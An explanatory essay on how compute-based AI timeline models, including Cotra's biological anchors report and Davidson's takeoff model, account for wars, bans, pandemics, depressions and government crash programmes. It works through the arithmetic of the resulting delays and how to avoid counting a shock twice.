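# How biological-anchors and compute-based AI timeline models treat wars, bans, pandemics and mobilization

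## What the four models calculate, and where a shock could enter

Compute-based timeline models forecast when advanced AI will arrive by estimating when someone could afford enough computing power to train it. The approach became popular in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that used the human brain and biological evolution to estimate how much computing power training would take. Her colleague Tom Davidson published a successor in 2023, and the research institute Epoch AI has built two broadly similar models, the Direct Approach (2023) and GATE (2025).

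The models produce a year, or a curve with a probability for each year, and people act on the results. As early as 2022, Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report mentioned anecdotal signs that her results were feeding into work on AI governance. But the results depend on trends in chip prices, software and budgets. Events such as a war that knocks out chip factories, an international ban on large training runs, a pandemic or a depression could slow those trends, and a government crash programme could speed them up. Anyone who uses a date from one of these models in a plan, a bet or a policy paper needs to know whether it already allows for such events. If it does, adding five years for a war counts the war twice. Otherwise, the date holds only if no such event happens.

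### Units and targets

Transformative AI (TAI) means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can. A forecast of one is not necessarily a forecast of the other, and the models have different targets. Cotra's target is a single trained system that would have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution once many copies of it were running. GATE's target is AI that can automate every task in the economy.

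A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a system. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blog post that looks back at Cotra's forecast. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so GPT-3 is at 23 and a system with ten times the training compute is at 24.

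Better algorithms get more out of each operation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Epoch AI explains in its GATE documentation that doubling software efficiency improves performance as much as doubling physical compute. The training requirement is the amount of effective compute needed to train TAI or AGI under a given model's assumptions.

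### The four models

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) put most of her effort into estimating how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. She weighted six "anchors", each a different way of estimating that requirement from biology. In Epoch's summary, their central estimates range from about 10^28 FLOP, based on what one brain computes between birth and age 32, to about 10^41 FLOP, based on everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. She then projected algorithmic efficiency, the price of compute, and willingness to spend to see when budgets would reach the requirement. This gave a probability for each year, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. In the note announcing the draft, *draft report on ai timelines*, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux".

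In Davidson's compute-centric model (2023), AI that can do part of the economy's work attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which brings more capable AI sooner. The inputs are the compute needed for AI that can do 100% of tasks, how much less is needed for AI that can do 20% of them, and the strength of this feedback. The outputs are an arrival date and a takeoff speed, which is the time between the 20% and 100% milestones. A slide deck on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives a median of about three years between the milestones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the feedback moved the median arrival date from 2053 to 2043.

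Epoch's Direct Approach (2023) uses scaling laws, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much training compute a language model would need before its long texts became nearly impossible to tell from human ones. Scaling laws are measured relationships that describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as training compute grows. The Direct Approach then combines the compute requirement with projections of investment, hardware and algorithms to produce a probability distribution over the year in which the requirement is met.

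GATE (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a model of economic growth that includes AI. It assumes a planner who divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximise the lifetime welfare of a representative household. The inputs include a default requirement of 36.5 orders of magnitude, a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025, and many parameters for chips, research and the wider economy. The output is a path for investment, automation and growth, including the year when AI becomes able to do everything.

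Some of the four models share inputs. Epoch took GATE's compute requirement from Cotra and its estimate of the returns to hardware research from Davidson, so if two of the dates agree, that is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent.

### Conditional and unconditional dates

Suppose a family sets off at noon to drive 300 kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour that takes three hours, plus a quarter of an hour to refuel, because the tank won't last the distance. The fuel stop is endogenous: it follows from other things in the calculation, namely the distance, the size of the tank and the car's thirst. A landslide that closes the road is an exogenous shock, an event that changes the arrival time although nothing in the calculation causes it. (There are harder cases, such as a ban on AI that AI progress itself provokes.)

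Now the family adds a shock term to the estimate, a one-in-twenty chance that a landslide closes the road and delays them by two hours. This term alone makes the average arrival six minutes later (a twentieth of two hours). Their original forecast, "we'll be there at 3:15", was conditional because it held only if the road stayed open. Adding similar terms for breakdowns and everything else that might happen would make the forecast unconditional, meaning that it allows for every event in proportion to its probability.

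Cotra's model is a conditional forecast, and there is nothing wrong with that. Some critics complained that it merely repackaged the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Astral Codex Ten replied that this is one background assumption among many, another being that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is useful if the reader grants them. That seems right, but someone still has to account for the events the model assumes away.

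### The sum underneath

Strip away the economics and the biology, and all four models close a gap. Astral Codex Ten calls the last step of Cotra's method "simple division", and it is:

T = (R − C) / g

T is the number of years until arrival. R is the training requirement and C is the effective compute of today's largest training run, both in orders of magnitude. The growth rate g is the number of orders of magnitude that the largest run gains per year. Effective compute is dollars spent times operations per dollar times algorithmic efficiency, and logarithms turn products into sums, so g is the sum of the growth rates of these three factors. Cotra instead fixed the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms and counted later algorithmic progress as a reduction in it, but the gap between R and C shrinks at the same rate either way.

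The slide deck on the compute-centric framework puts growth in effective training compute over "the last decade" at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from spending, 0.1 from cheaper compute and 0.4 from algorithms, or 1 in total. If today's largest run used 10^26 FLOP and the requirement were 10^32, the gap would be 6 orders of magnitude, and arrival would be six years away at that rate.

Next, investors take fright and hold spending on the largest runs flat for three years. Hardware and algorithms together still add 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so the gap narrows by 1.5 over those years instead of 3. The remaining 4.5 take another four and a half years at the old rate of 1 a year. Arrival therefore comes after seven and a half years instead of six, a delay of a year and a half. In general, the delay is the length of the halt multiplied by the share of growth that stopped. This assumes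 that the halt ends before arrival and that spending then resumes its old growth rate without catching up to its old path. If spending caught up fully by the original arrival date, there would be no delay.

The second case is destruction. Suppose a war destroys 90% of the chips and growth is otherwise unchanged. The largest possible training run shrinks to a tenth of its former size, a loss of one order of magnitude, which takes one year to recover at a growth rate of one order of magnitude a year. The delay is short because the scale is logarithmic; losing half the chips would cause a delay of only 0.3 of a year, under four months. The real delay could be longer, because a war that destroyed nine chips in ten would almost certainly disrupt the factories too, lowering g as well as C. It could also be shorter, because the largest training run uses only a small fraction of the world's chips.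 GATE's defaults put the compute available for running AI systems at 10^28 FLOP a year, 200 times its figure for the largest run. A tenth of that would still be 20 times what the largest run needs, if a government could gather the surviving chips in one place.

The date depends heavily on g. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch's later data put the figure at 10.7-fold. These rates equal 0.56 and 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Closing the gap of 6 orders of magnitude takes almost eleven years at the slower rate and just under six at the faster one. In this example, an ordinary mistake about a trend therefore moved the date by about five years, more than three times as much as the spending halt did. Losing an order of magnitude also causes a longer delay at the slower rate, 1.8 years instead of one.

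Real models don't keep g constant, and the delay a shock causes depends on why g changes. Suppose growth speeds up from 1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, which is the slide deck's median guess for the final stretch before full automation. If growth speeds up because time passes, the lost order of magnitude is made up at the end, at the faster rate, and the delay is about nine months. If growth speeds up because better AI does more of the research, as in Davidson's model, the shock postpones the speed-up too. The lost order of magnitude then has to be made up at the old rate, and the delay is a full year.

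### Auditing a model

To find out what a given date assumes about wars, bans and the rest takes three steps.

The first step is to read the conditions stated for each model. Epoch calls GATE's results "conditional forecasts" and says they do not represent its own forecasts. The conditions it names are economic and technical, chiefly that AI capabilities improve only through more physical compute and better algorithms. The slide deck's limitations page mentions data, deployment lags and continuous progress, but not wars. Second-hand summaries aren't a safe substitute for reading the original conditions. Epoch's 2022 guide describes Cotra's report as ignoring "exogenous events that could hamper development", but a few lines later it relays her argument that the model overstates the chance of TAI in the near term because of unforeseen bottlenecks, such as regulation. Cotra therefore considered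 regulation, even though the model's arithmetic leaves it out.

A model's output can differ from its author's opinion, so the same step should establish which of the two a date represents. Cotra (2022), in *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, separated the results of "the bio anchors modeling exercise" from her "all-things-considered probabilities", although the two were fairly close in 2020. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which defends the report against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that much of his critique misreads the connection between compute estimates and all-things-considered timelines. A date that represents its author's opinion may already include a discount for war or regulation that isn't in the spreadsheet.

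The second step is to trace which input the event would change. The table gives the most natural entry points.

| Event | Where it enters | What happens in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| War that destroys data centres and chip factories | C, and the hardware and spending parts of g | A one-off drop, then slower growth until the factories are back |
| Ban on training runs above a certain size | Spending and hardware parts of g | The largest run stops growing, while algorithms may go on improving |
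| Pandemic | Potentially all three parts of g | Slower growth while staff and supply chains recover |
| Depression | Spending part of g | Budgets flatten or shrink |
| Mobilization or crash programme | Spending part of g | A jump in spending, up to whatever ceiling the model sets |
| Ban on using systems already trained | Nowhere | The training date stays put and the impact comes later |

The last row is hard to fit into the models because TAI is defined by its effects on the world, while T is the date when somebody can pay for the training run. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his plain-language account of Cotra's report, Holden Karnofsky says the report estimates when training will be "cheap enough that we can expect someone to do it". He lists the assumption that computing power is the bottleneck as one reason the forecast could be too early. A law that forbids hospitals, banks and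 ministries to use a finished system doesn't change R, C or g, so the reader has to add the delay after T.

The third step is to check whether the author set the input's range with such events in mind, because a parameter that could represent a shock may not include one. In GATE, for example, 30% of the chip stock disappears every year. Epoch derived that figure from the failure rate of 18,688 graphics chips in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, so it covers only wear and tear. A reader who wants to model wartime losses, such as chips destroyed by bombing, has to add them.

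GATE uses Davidson's estimate of returns to hardware research, which is based on data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Those years include a global financial crisis and a pandemic, so the estimate already reflects any effect they had on chip progress. A further deduction for an ordinary recession would partly count that effect twice, but the data don't cover a great-power war.

For each event, the three steps lead to one of four answers:

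- Explicit term. The model gives the event a probability and an effect, for instance a hazard rate (the chance per year that it happens, given that it hasn't yet) together with a number of years lost. The reader can dispute the numbers but should replace them, not add to them.
- Absorbed in a range. No separate term exists, but the author widened an input's range, or fitted it to data, in a way that covers the event. Only the part that goes beyond what the range covers needs adding.
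- Excluded by a stated condition. The author says that the date holds only if the event doesn't happen. The whole correction falls to the reader.
- Not mentioned. The usual correction is the same as for an exclusion, but with less confidence, since an author who never mentions pandemics may still have drawn a trend line straight through one.

Within a single model, the answer can be different for a depression than for a war. It can also depend on whether the event pushes a quantity up or down. An author may have had a wartime crash programme in mind when deciding how high spending could go, but not have considered war when deciding how far it could fall.

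## The biological anchors report: shocks set aside, mobilization used to set the spending ceiling

Cotra's forecast is conditional on no outside event stopping AI research. A commenter on her August 2022 update quoted the sentence in which she set aside "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". In the audit's terms, this is an exclusion by a stated condition, so the reader has to make the whole adjustment for a war or a ban.

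The condition excludes a war that destroys chip factories or a treaty against large training runs, since either would halt normal progress. A recession that trims budgets for two years would only slow progress, and a pandemic could do either. It is unclear whether the condition excludes milder events like these, so the reader has to check the inputs one by one. The condition also covers only events that hold AI back. Crash programmes affect the forecast through the spending ceiling instead.

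The commenter accepted conditional forecasts as long as they are labeled as conditional, but worried that if regulation delayed progress by twenty years, every such timeline would look bad in hindsight for having left out one of the biggest factors. The commenter also thought bans were particularly relevant to compute-based models. Compute comes from factories that cost billions of dollars and that governments can easily control, so if compute really is the bottleneck, a ban is more practical than it would be for most technologies.

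Cotra's own median is separate from the 2052 date. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that the 2022 update moved it from 2050 to 2040. (The same post gets about 2090 by feeding a forecasting tournament's inputs into Cotra's model.) The commenter wasn't sure whether the 2040 date assumed that nobody would coordinate a slowdown. Because that date is a personal judgment, it may already allow for one. The 2052 date is easier to correct because its inputs are visible.

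### From affordable to built

Cotra's curve gives the probability that training transformative AI will be affordable by a given year. Karnofsky tells lay readers that they can "roughly" read it as the chance that someone will have developed transformative AI by then, but development could come before or after training becomes affordable.

Transformative AI could be built later than the date when training it becomes affordable. A developer still has to decide to spend the money, assemble the data, do the engineering and run the training, and then the system has to spread through the economy. Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed in 2022 that all this would take between zero and four years. A ban can make the gap much longer. Read strictly, Cotra's 2052 date is when the compute becomes affordable, so a law against large training runs wouldn't make it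 wrong. An estimate of when the system will be built should therefore treat a ban as a limit on the largest run, whatever happens to chip prices.

TAI could also be built earlier by a cheaper route. Epoch AI's guide describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force approach, which makes the report's date a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of TAI. Karnofsky similarly defends the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. But like the report, this bound assumes that work goes on as normal, and a long war could push the real date past it.

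### The training requirement

Cotra spread 90% of her probability over six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low. These are the figures in Epoch AI's guide:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
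| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Hobbhahn's table of Cotra's inputs swaps two of these weights, with 20% on the short horizon and 15% on the long one. The three neural-network anchors total 65% in both versions.

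For those three anchors, Cotra used one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the system uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centred her estimate of F on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. She centred it on about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with the number of parameters.

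H is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. The quality of a customer-service reply is clear within seconds or minutes, so H is short. Abilities that natural selection shaped over generations might need a horizon of years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and her range runs from one subjective second to several years.

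None of these terms depends on politics or the state of the world economy. Cotra's curve reaches only about 78% by 2100. The remaining 22% comes from the 10% reserve and the high end of the anchors' ranges. It reflects doubt about how hard the problem is and includes no allowance for catastrophe, so a reader can add a chance of war without double counting.

### Hardware, algorithms and the ceiling on spending

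Three trends determine what a project can afford. For hardware, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of compute would then halve every two and a half years, with a floor about six orders of magnitude below the starting price.

For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition systems, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months up to 2019. She assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years, and Astral Codex Ten reproduces her reasons. Researchers could tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark, but nobody can yet tune to TAI, and a transformative system might need advances on several partly independent problems. She chose the slower rate for these technical reasons, not as a margin for wars or bans.

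In the report's forecast, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the cost doubles every two years until it reaches a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra justified this ceiling by pointing to past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, puts that project's peak spending at about 0.5% of US GDP, roughly half the ceiling.

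One reader objected that multinational companies might draw on the whole world's economy, which would make the ceiling perhaps four times higher. Cotra replied that she had considered using world output. She found that she then wanted a smaller percentage, because cooperation across the world would probably be thinner than cooperation inside something the size of a nation. She settled on GDP because it offered more points of comparison. (The stakes are modest. On the assumptions of the next section, a ceiling four times as high brings the median forward by about two and a half years.)

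Cotra considered government mobilization when she set the spending ceiling, but none of her inputs represents how far a war or a panic could reduce spending. Her path also rises to that ceiling only gradually. If US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, the path passes the Manhattan Project's share of GDP around 2040 and reaches the ceiling around 2042. A crash programme in 2030 at 0.5% of GDP would spend about $140 billion on a single run, 25 times what her path has for that year. That would considerably raise the chance of TAI in the 2030s. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American state project could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which Cotra's path reaches only around 2035.

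A Manhattan-sized programme would not change the 2052 median, because by then the report's projected spending has already been at its ceiling of 1% of GDP for a decade. Taking years off 2052 for such a programme would count it twice. Only spending above that ceiling, or a programme that also speeds up chips and algorithms, would justify an earlier median.

### Five lost years

The ceiling has the same effect in the other direction. Suppose investors lose interest, and spending on the largest run stops growing for five years at some point before 2042. Spending then reaches the ceiling around 2048 instead of 2042. The delay is about five and a half years, slightly longer than the pause, because the ceiling keeps rising with GDP. From 2048 onwards, spending is exactly what it would have been without the pause. The amount of compute anybody can afford in 2052 and the probability of TAI by that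 year are therefore unchanged, so the median doesn't move.

The calculation needs a few more assumptions if progress in chips or algorithms also stops. One is that better algorithms halve the training requirement every three years, the slow end of the range in Epoch AI's guide. Another is that after each halt the trend resumes at its old rate and never makes up for the delay. The limits on hardware and algorithms must also lie beyond the median. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* puts them some 45 to 50 years out, which is later than the median.

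| What stops for five years | Year spending reaches the ceiling | Median year for TAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2042 | 2052 |
| Growth in spending | 2048 | 2052 |
| Algorithmic progress | 2042 | 2054 |
| Fall in the price of compute | 2042 | 2054–55 |
| Algorithms and price of compute | 2042 | almost 2057 |
| All three | 2048 | almost 2057 |

In the hardware row, five years without cheaper compute means two missed price halvings, a shortfall of a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows by about 0.37 orders of magnitude a year until 2042, then by about 0.23, because spending can then grow only as fast as GDP. The project still has the shortfall when spending reaches that ceiling, so it has to make it up at the slower rate, which takes a little over two and a half years instead of about 1.6. If algorithms improve faster, halving the compute requirement every two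 years, the hardware delay shrinks and the algorithm delay grows, each by about half a year.

The median forecast is robust to a funding collapse, but the forecast for the early years, which most worry people who plan for short timelines, is not. Cotra's model gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, when spending is still far below its ceiling of 1% of GDP. A halt in spending growth from 2025 to 2030 pushes that 10% date to about 2033.

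A halt in spending growth would have to last almost nine years to delay the median, which is 2052. A depression that permanently lowered GDP by 10% would delay it by only about ten weeks. Low spending in 2052 itself would matter more. If governments at war needed the money, and the maximum spending on a training run fell from 1% of GDP to 0.1% and stayed there, the median would slip by more than four years.

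The arithmetic is sound, but the result is insensitive to spending partly because Cotra's model treats its three trends as independent. If investors withdraw for five years in the model, chips still get cheaper and algorithms still improve at the same pace. In reality, the money for large training runs also pays for many of the researchers and gives chipmakers a reason to design faster chips. A long funding collapse would probably look more like the last row of the table than the second.

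### Hobbhahn's reweighting

Cotra's spreadsheet has no input for war, and Hobbhahn tried to work around that. In 2022 he published several variants of the model. His "best guess" changed mostly technical inputs, especially the speed of algorithmic progress, and gave a median of about 2036. In another variant, which represented his overall view, he adjusted the weights on the anchors to account for things the model omits, including pandemics, wars and global economic disruptions, and got a median of about 2041.

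The weights describe uncertainty about the training requirement. A war in East Asia could cut the supply of chips to a fraction of its former level, but training a brain-like system would still take the same number of operations. War should therefore be modeled through the trends in hardware and spending, and perhaps algorithms.

Putting the risk of shocks in the anchor weights also distorts the forecast in practice. Hobbhahn gives the evolution anchor 3% weight in his best guess and 5% in his overall view. According to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, that anchor alone doesn't give a 50% chance of TAI until about 2090, and the probability stays near 50% even after 2100. Weight on it therefore represents a delay of many decades, or TAI never arriving, whereas most wars and pandemics end within a few years.

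The largest change went the other way: the short-horizon anchor gained six percentage points, taken from the medium and long horizons. On its own, that lowers the estimated compute needed for TAI and brings the date forward. He also assumed that hardware would improve slightly more slowly and that the system would need somewhat more compute, both of which push the date back. Readers therefore can't work out from the final date of 2041 how many years he allowed for a war.

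If new systems show that short horizons are enough, a sensible forecaster moves weight to the short-horizon anchor. Doing so also removes whatever part of the old weights stood for war, even though war is no less likely than before.

Still, Hobbhahn's approach has some merit. He openly told readers to ignore the individual weights and look only at the final distribution, which can express a belief about war even if the weights behind it are odd. Some of what he wanted to include, such as "unknown unknowns", has no natural input in the model. He also saw a better place for the uncertainty, in the trends for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten quotes his complaint that the model was overconfident because each followed a single fixed trend instead of a range that changes over time. Such a range could include a slow tail for years of war or shortage. By December 2023 Hobbhahn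 had moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

### The forecast against 2020–2026

Cotra's forecast now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten puts the current debate over AI timelines mostly between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If shocks were the main threat to her forecast, it should look too early by now, because since she circulated her draft the world has been through a pandemic, a global chip shortage and American controls on exports of advanced chips.

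Not everyone accepts that the date has failed. Cotra's definition of TAI is demanding, because the technology must raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% when used everywhere it is profitable. A forecaster who uses that definition can still defend a date around 2045 or 2050. But the growth rates Cotra used as inputs can already be compared with the record, regardless of the definition.

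Cotra's path puts the largest training run of 2025 at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, from $1 billion of spending at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI described its hypothetical state project of 2 × 10^29 FLOP as about 500 times the largest run at the time, which also comes to 4 × 10^26. Her forecast, made five years earlier, was very close. GATE's figure for the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25, so the record runs were still well short of her path when the year began. The comparison has to be between single runs, because the data centres that technology companies announce also serve customers, run experiments and train many smaller models, and using their total budgets would make Cotra's forecast look far too cautious.

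The forecast's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. In Astral Codex Ten's account, which draws on a 2025 scorecard by John Crox, algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.0-fold a year, where Cotra and Davidson had expected about 1.3-fold. Cotra based her estimate on an image-recognition benchmark, an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, and progress on harder tasks was much faster. The 3.0 figure may itself be too low, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more.

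Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra's spending and hardware trends were close, except that she left out the growing length of training runs. That verdict is a little generous for the years ahead. She expected growth in the size of training runs to slow after 2025, and her inputs from then on imply that physical compute grows by a factor of about 1.9 each year. The scorecard's figure, which also includes companies' plans for the next few years, is 3.6.

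Rerunning the earlier calculation with 3.0-fold algorithmic progress from 2025 brings forward the effective compute Cotra expected in 2052 to around 2037, if everything else stays the same and her limit on total algorithmic gains is ignored. Correcting this one trend moves the median by fifteen years, three times as far as stopping all three trends for five years.

Correcting the growth in physical compute as well, to 3.6-fold a year, brings the forecast forward by only about one or two more years, because on current trends spending would reach the ceiling by 2031. The ceiling therefore matters more than it did in 2020, when her projected spending didn't reach it until the 2040s. Whether a government would spend more than 1% of GDP is now a practical question.

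None of the three events halted the normal progress of AI research, so the years since 2020 haven't tested the condition Cotra stated, and they don't show that shocks can be ignored. Export controls limited what Chinese developers could buy, but her model is about the largest training run anywhere, which American companies can keep enlarging. No one knows how fast compute would have grown without the pandemic and the shortage, and the error on algorithms was big enough to hide a delay of a year or two from either.

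## The compute-centric takeoff model: investment that responds to AI progress

Davidson's model links spending, chips and algorithms, which Cotra's model treats as independent trends. This should make Davidson's model better for studying shocks, because a shock to one trend affects the others. But it also includes a surge of investment that closely resembles mobilization, and a reader who doesn't know this will probably count the surge twice.

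### The loop, step by step

Like Cotra, Davidson starts with an estimate of the compute needed for training. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he raises her median from 10^35 to 10^36 FLOP because he is forecasting AGI, which he thinks is harder to build than TAI.

He then estimates how much less compute it would take to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do all of them, weighting each task by the wages people earned doing it in 2020. His best guess is four orders of magnitude less, or 10^32 FLOP, though a gap of one or eight wouldn't surprise him. A curve through the two requirements gives f, the share of tasks that AI can do after a training run of a given size. The model counts a task as automated once a training run has passed that task's threshold and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

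World output, Y, then follows from a formula:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of human workers, and C is the effective compute that runs AI systems. When f is 0, compute has no effect and the formula is the textbook one for output from capital and workers. When f is 1, compute has replaced workers entirely. As f rises from 0 to 1, each newly automated task shifts weight from L, which barely grows, to C, which grows very fast, so output grows faster.

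Some of the extra output buys chips:

money for the largest run = Y × (share of Y spent on compute) × (share of compute used in the largest run)

The full model also keeps track of chips bought in earlier years.

Research follows the same pattern as output. The input to software research is L^(1 − f) × C^f, so AI gradually takes over from human researchers. Hardware research also needs laboratories and equipment, which get a fixed weight of 0.3, and people and AI share the remaining 0.7. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research produces 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software the figure is 1.25, half the estimate from image-recognition data, the same discount Cotra applied. Better chips and algorithms make the next training run larger, and the larger run automates more tasks, which increases research further.

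These are the report's simplified equations. The full simulation gives more weight to bottlenecks, where the tasks AI can't do yet hold back everything else.

Davidson uses continuous growth rates, so a quantity growing at "100%" multiplies by about 2.7 in a year. If effective compute grows at that rate, then once AI has automated about 25% of tasks, it contributes as much to the growth of research as rising human budgets do. For spending on compute, the two contributions are equal at about 45%. Bottlenecks raise both figures somewhat. Below these levels of automation, growth comes mainly from rising human spending, so the model's results depend heavily on its assumptions about investors and governments.

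### What happens at wake-up

Davidson expects that at some point "key actors" will realise that advanced AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. He calls this "wake-up", and his list of key actors consists of the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries. In the model's default settings, wake-up happens when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Investment then switches to faster growth:

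| Input | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware research | 5% | 17% |
| Spending on software research | 20% | 25% |
| Share of the world's compute used in the largest run | 0% from 2030 | 75% |

World chip production also grows, at 22% after wake-up. Spending on the largest run therefore grows at 97% while that run's share of compute is rising, and at 22% once the share has peaked. Davidson calls such numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and they aren't entirely consistent. His summary gives 75% for the growth of the largest run's share, but his derivation gives about 110%.

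The model also caps spending. Compute spending stops rising as a share of the economy at 10% of world output, and the largest training run can use at most about a tenth of the world's compute. Together these caps allow roughly 1% of world output for a single training run, four times Cotra's ceiling. One of Davidson's footnotes assumes 30% of world output instead of 10%, which raises the ceiling for a single run to 3%, so anyone quoting the ceiling should check the setting in the online version, the "playground". Spending on hardware research levels off at 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion, some 35 times its level when Davidson wrote. In most runs of the model, AGI arrives before compute spending reaches 10% of output. The growth rates matter more in this model than the ceilings, whereas Cotra's median depended on her ceiling.

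### Mobilization without a war

The chapter on investment uses war only to help guess how fast the world could expand chip production if it tried as hard as it could. Davidson looked at the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which had grown at 14–29%; at factory construction times, which implied growth of 14–35%; and at munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew at 20–45%, and in the United States at up to 80%. He lowered the munitions figure because chip supply chains are more complicated and nobody can refit a car plant to make advanced chips. The 22% is an average of the three.

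His 17% for hardware research has a similar origin. American defence research grew at 15% between 1950 and 1962, and space research at 36% between 1954 and 1966. He also cites the pandemic as evidence that scientists can change fields quickly, since the number of papers on covid-19 grew almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020.

So the forecast already includes something close to a wartime effort, but AI's economic and strategic value sets it off, and war doesn't. In the audit's terms, mobilization is partly endogenous. If a government poured money into AI because of a war before AI could do 6% of tasks, nothing in the model would represent that money, and the reader would have to add it. After wake-up, most of it would duplicate spending that the model already assumes. (It is less clear where to put a race between governments that AI progress itself starts.)

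After wake-up, extra money would also buy less. Davidson argues that the supply of chips and skilled people, rather than willingness to pay, will then limit investment. He gives the example of someone who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI chips when NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was about $10 billion a year, and couldn't have bought that many. A war that makes governments more willing to spend would therefore add little at this stage, while one that destroys chip factories would hit the tightest constraint in the model.

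Even after wake-up, the model raises only the growth rate of research spending and never lets the level jump, so it leaves out one kind of crash programme. Davidson worries that this makes it too conservative. The omission matters a lot because progress depends on cumulative research. If hardware budgets have long grown at 5% a year, past spending adds up to 20 years' worth at the current level. If annual spending then starts growing at 17%, the cumulative total is still growing at only about 8% after five years. Davidson estimates that chips would take more than ten years to start improving at the new pace. A government that doubled the world's hardware research budget overnight would immediately raise the total's growth from 5% to 10%, ignoring wasted and duplicated effort, which would be considerable. In the model, growth takes about seven years after wake-up to reach 10%. A reader who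 expects such a state programme can adjust the forecast for it without double counting.

### Delays Davidson names

Davidson trusts the model more on how fast AI's capabilities grow than on how fast its effects on the world grow. He says his measures of impact "don't account for various possible delays" from regulation, shortages of physical equipment and labour, and the tedious work of fitting AI into existing organisations. In a footnote, he adds incumbents who resist automation.

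His definition of automation leaves these delays out. AI can "readily" perform a task if making the necessary changes would be profitable and organisations could make them within a year by prioritising them. The date for 20% automation is thus the date when AI could do a fifth of cognitive work, and it does not change if hospitals and courts refuse to use AI.

The same refusal could affect the loop, since automated research and higher output accelerate it. Davidson doesn't expect large delays from regulation or integration in the "back-end" industries that drive AI progress, such as AI research and chip manufacturing. This assumption is a reasonable simplification for a ban on AI doctors, but it fails for a law that keeps AI out of AI research.

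Davidson simulated the same scenarios with and without the speed-up from AI automation. He did so for another purpose, but the comparison gives a rough idea of what such a law could do. In his medium best-guess scenario, going from 20% to 100% automation took 5 years with the speed-up and 14 years without it. With a low training requirement, it took 3.7 years with the speed-up and 16.5 without it. In the medium case, a worldwide law that everybody obeyed and that banned AI entirely from research and production would therefore add about nine years. A real law would add less because it would have loopholes.

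The delays in the model are ordinary industrial ones. New chip designs improve computing power only as factories produce chips based on them, and users can turn on an extra lag between design and production.

### What the random draws cover

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account, describes the model as an endogenous growth model. An outside event could still be represented by changing the inputs, which Davidson varies at random over many runs. He uses these runs to estimate how gradual the takeoff will be, for example whether world output will complete a doubling over four years before it starts to double within a single year. Davidson puts the probability of that at 74% if the median training requirement is about 10^36 FLOP, and at 49% if it is about 10^31.

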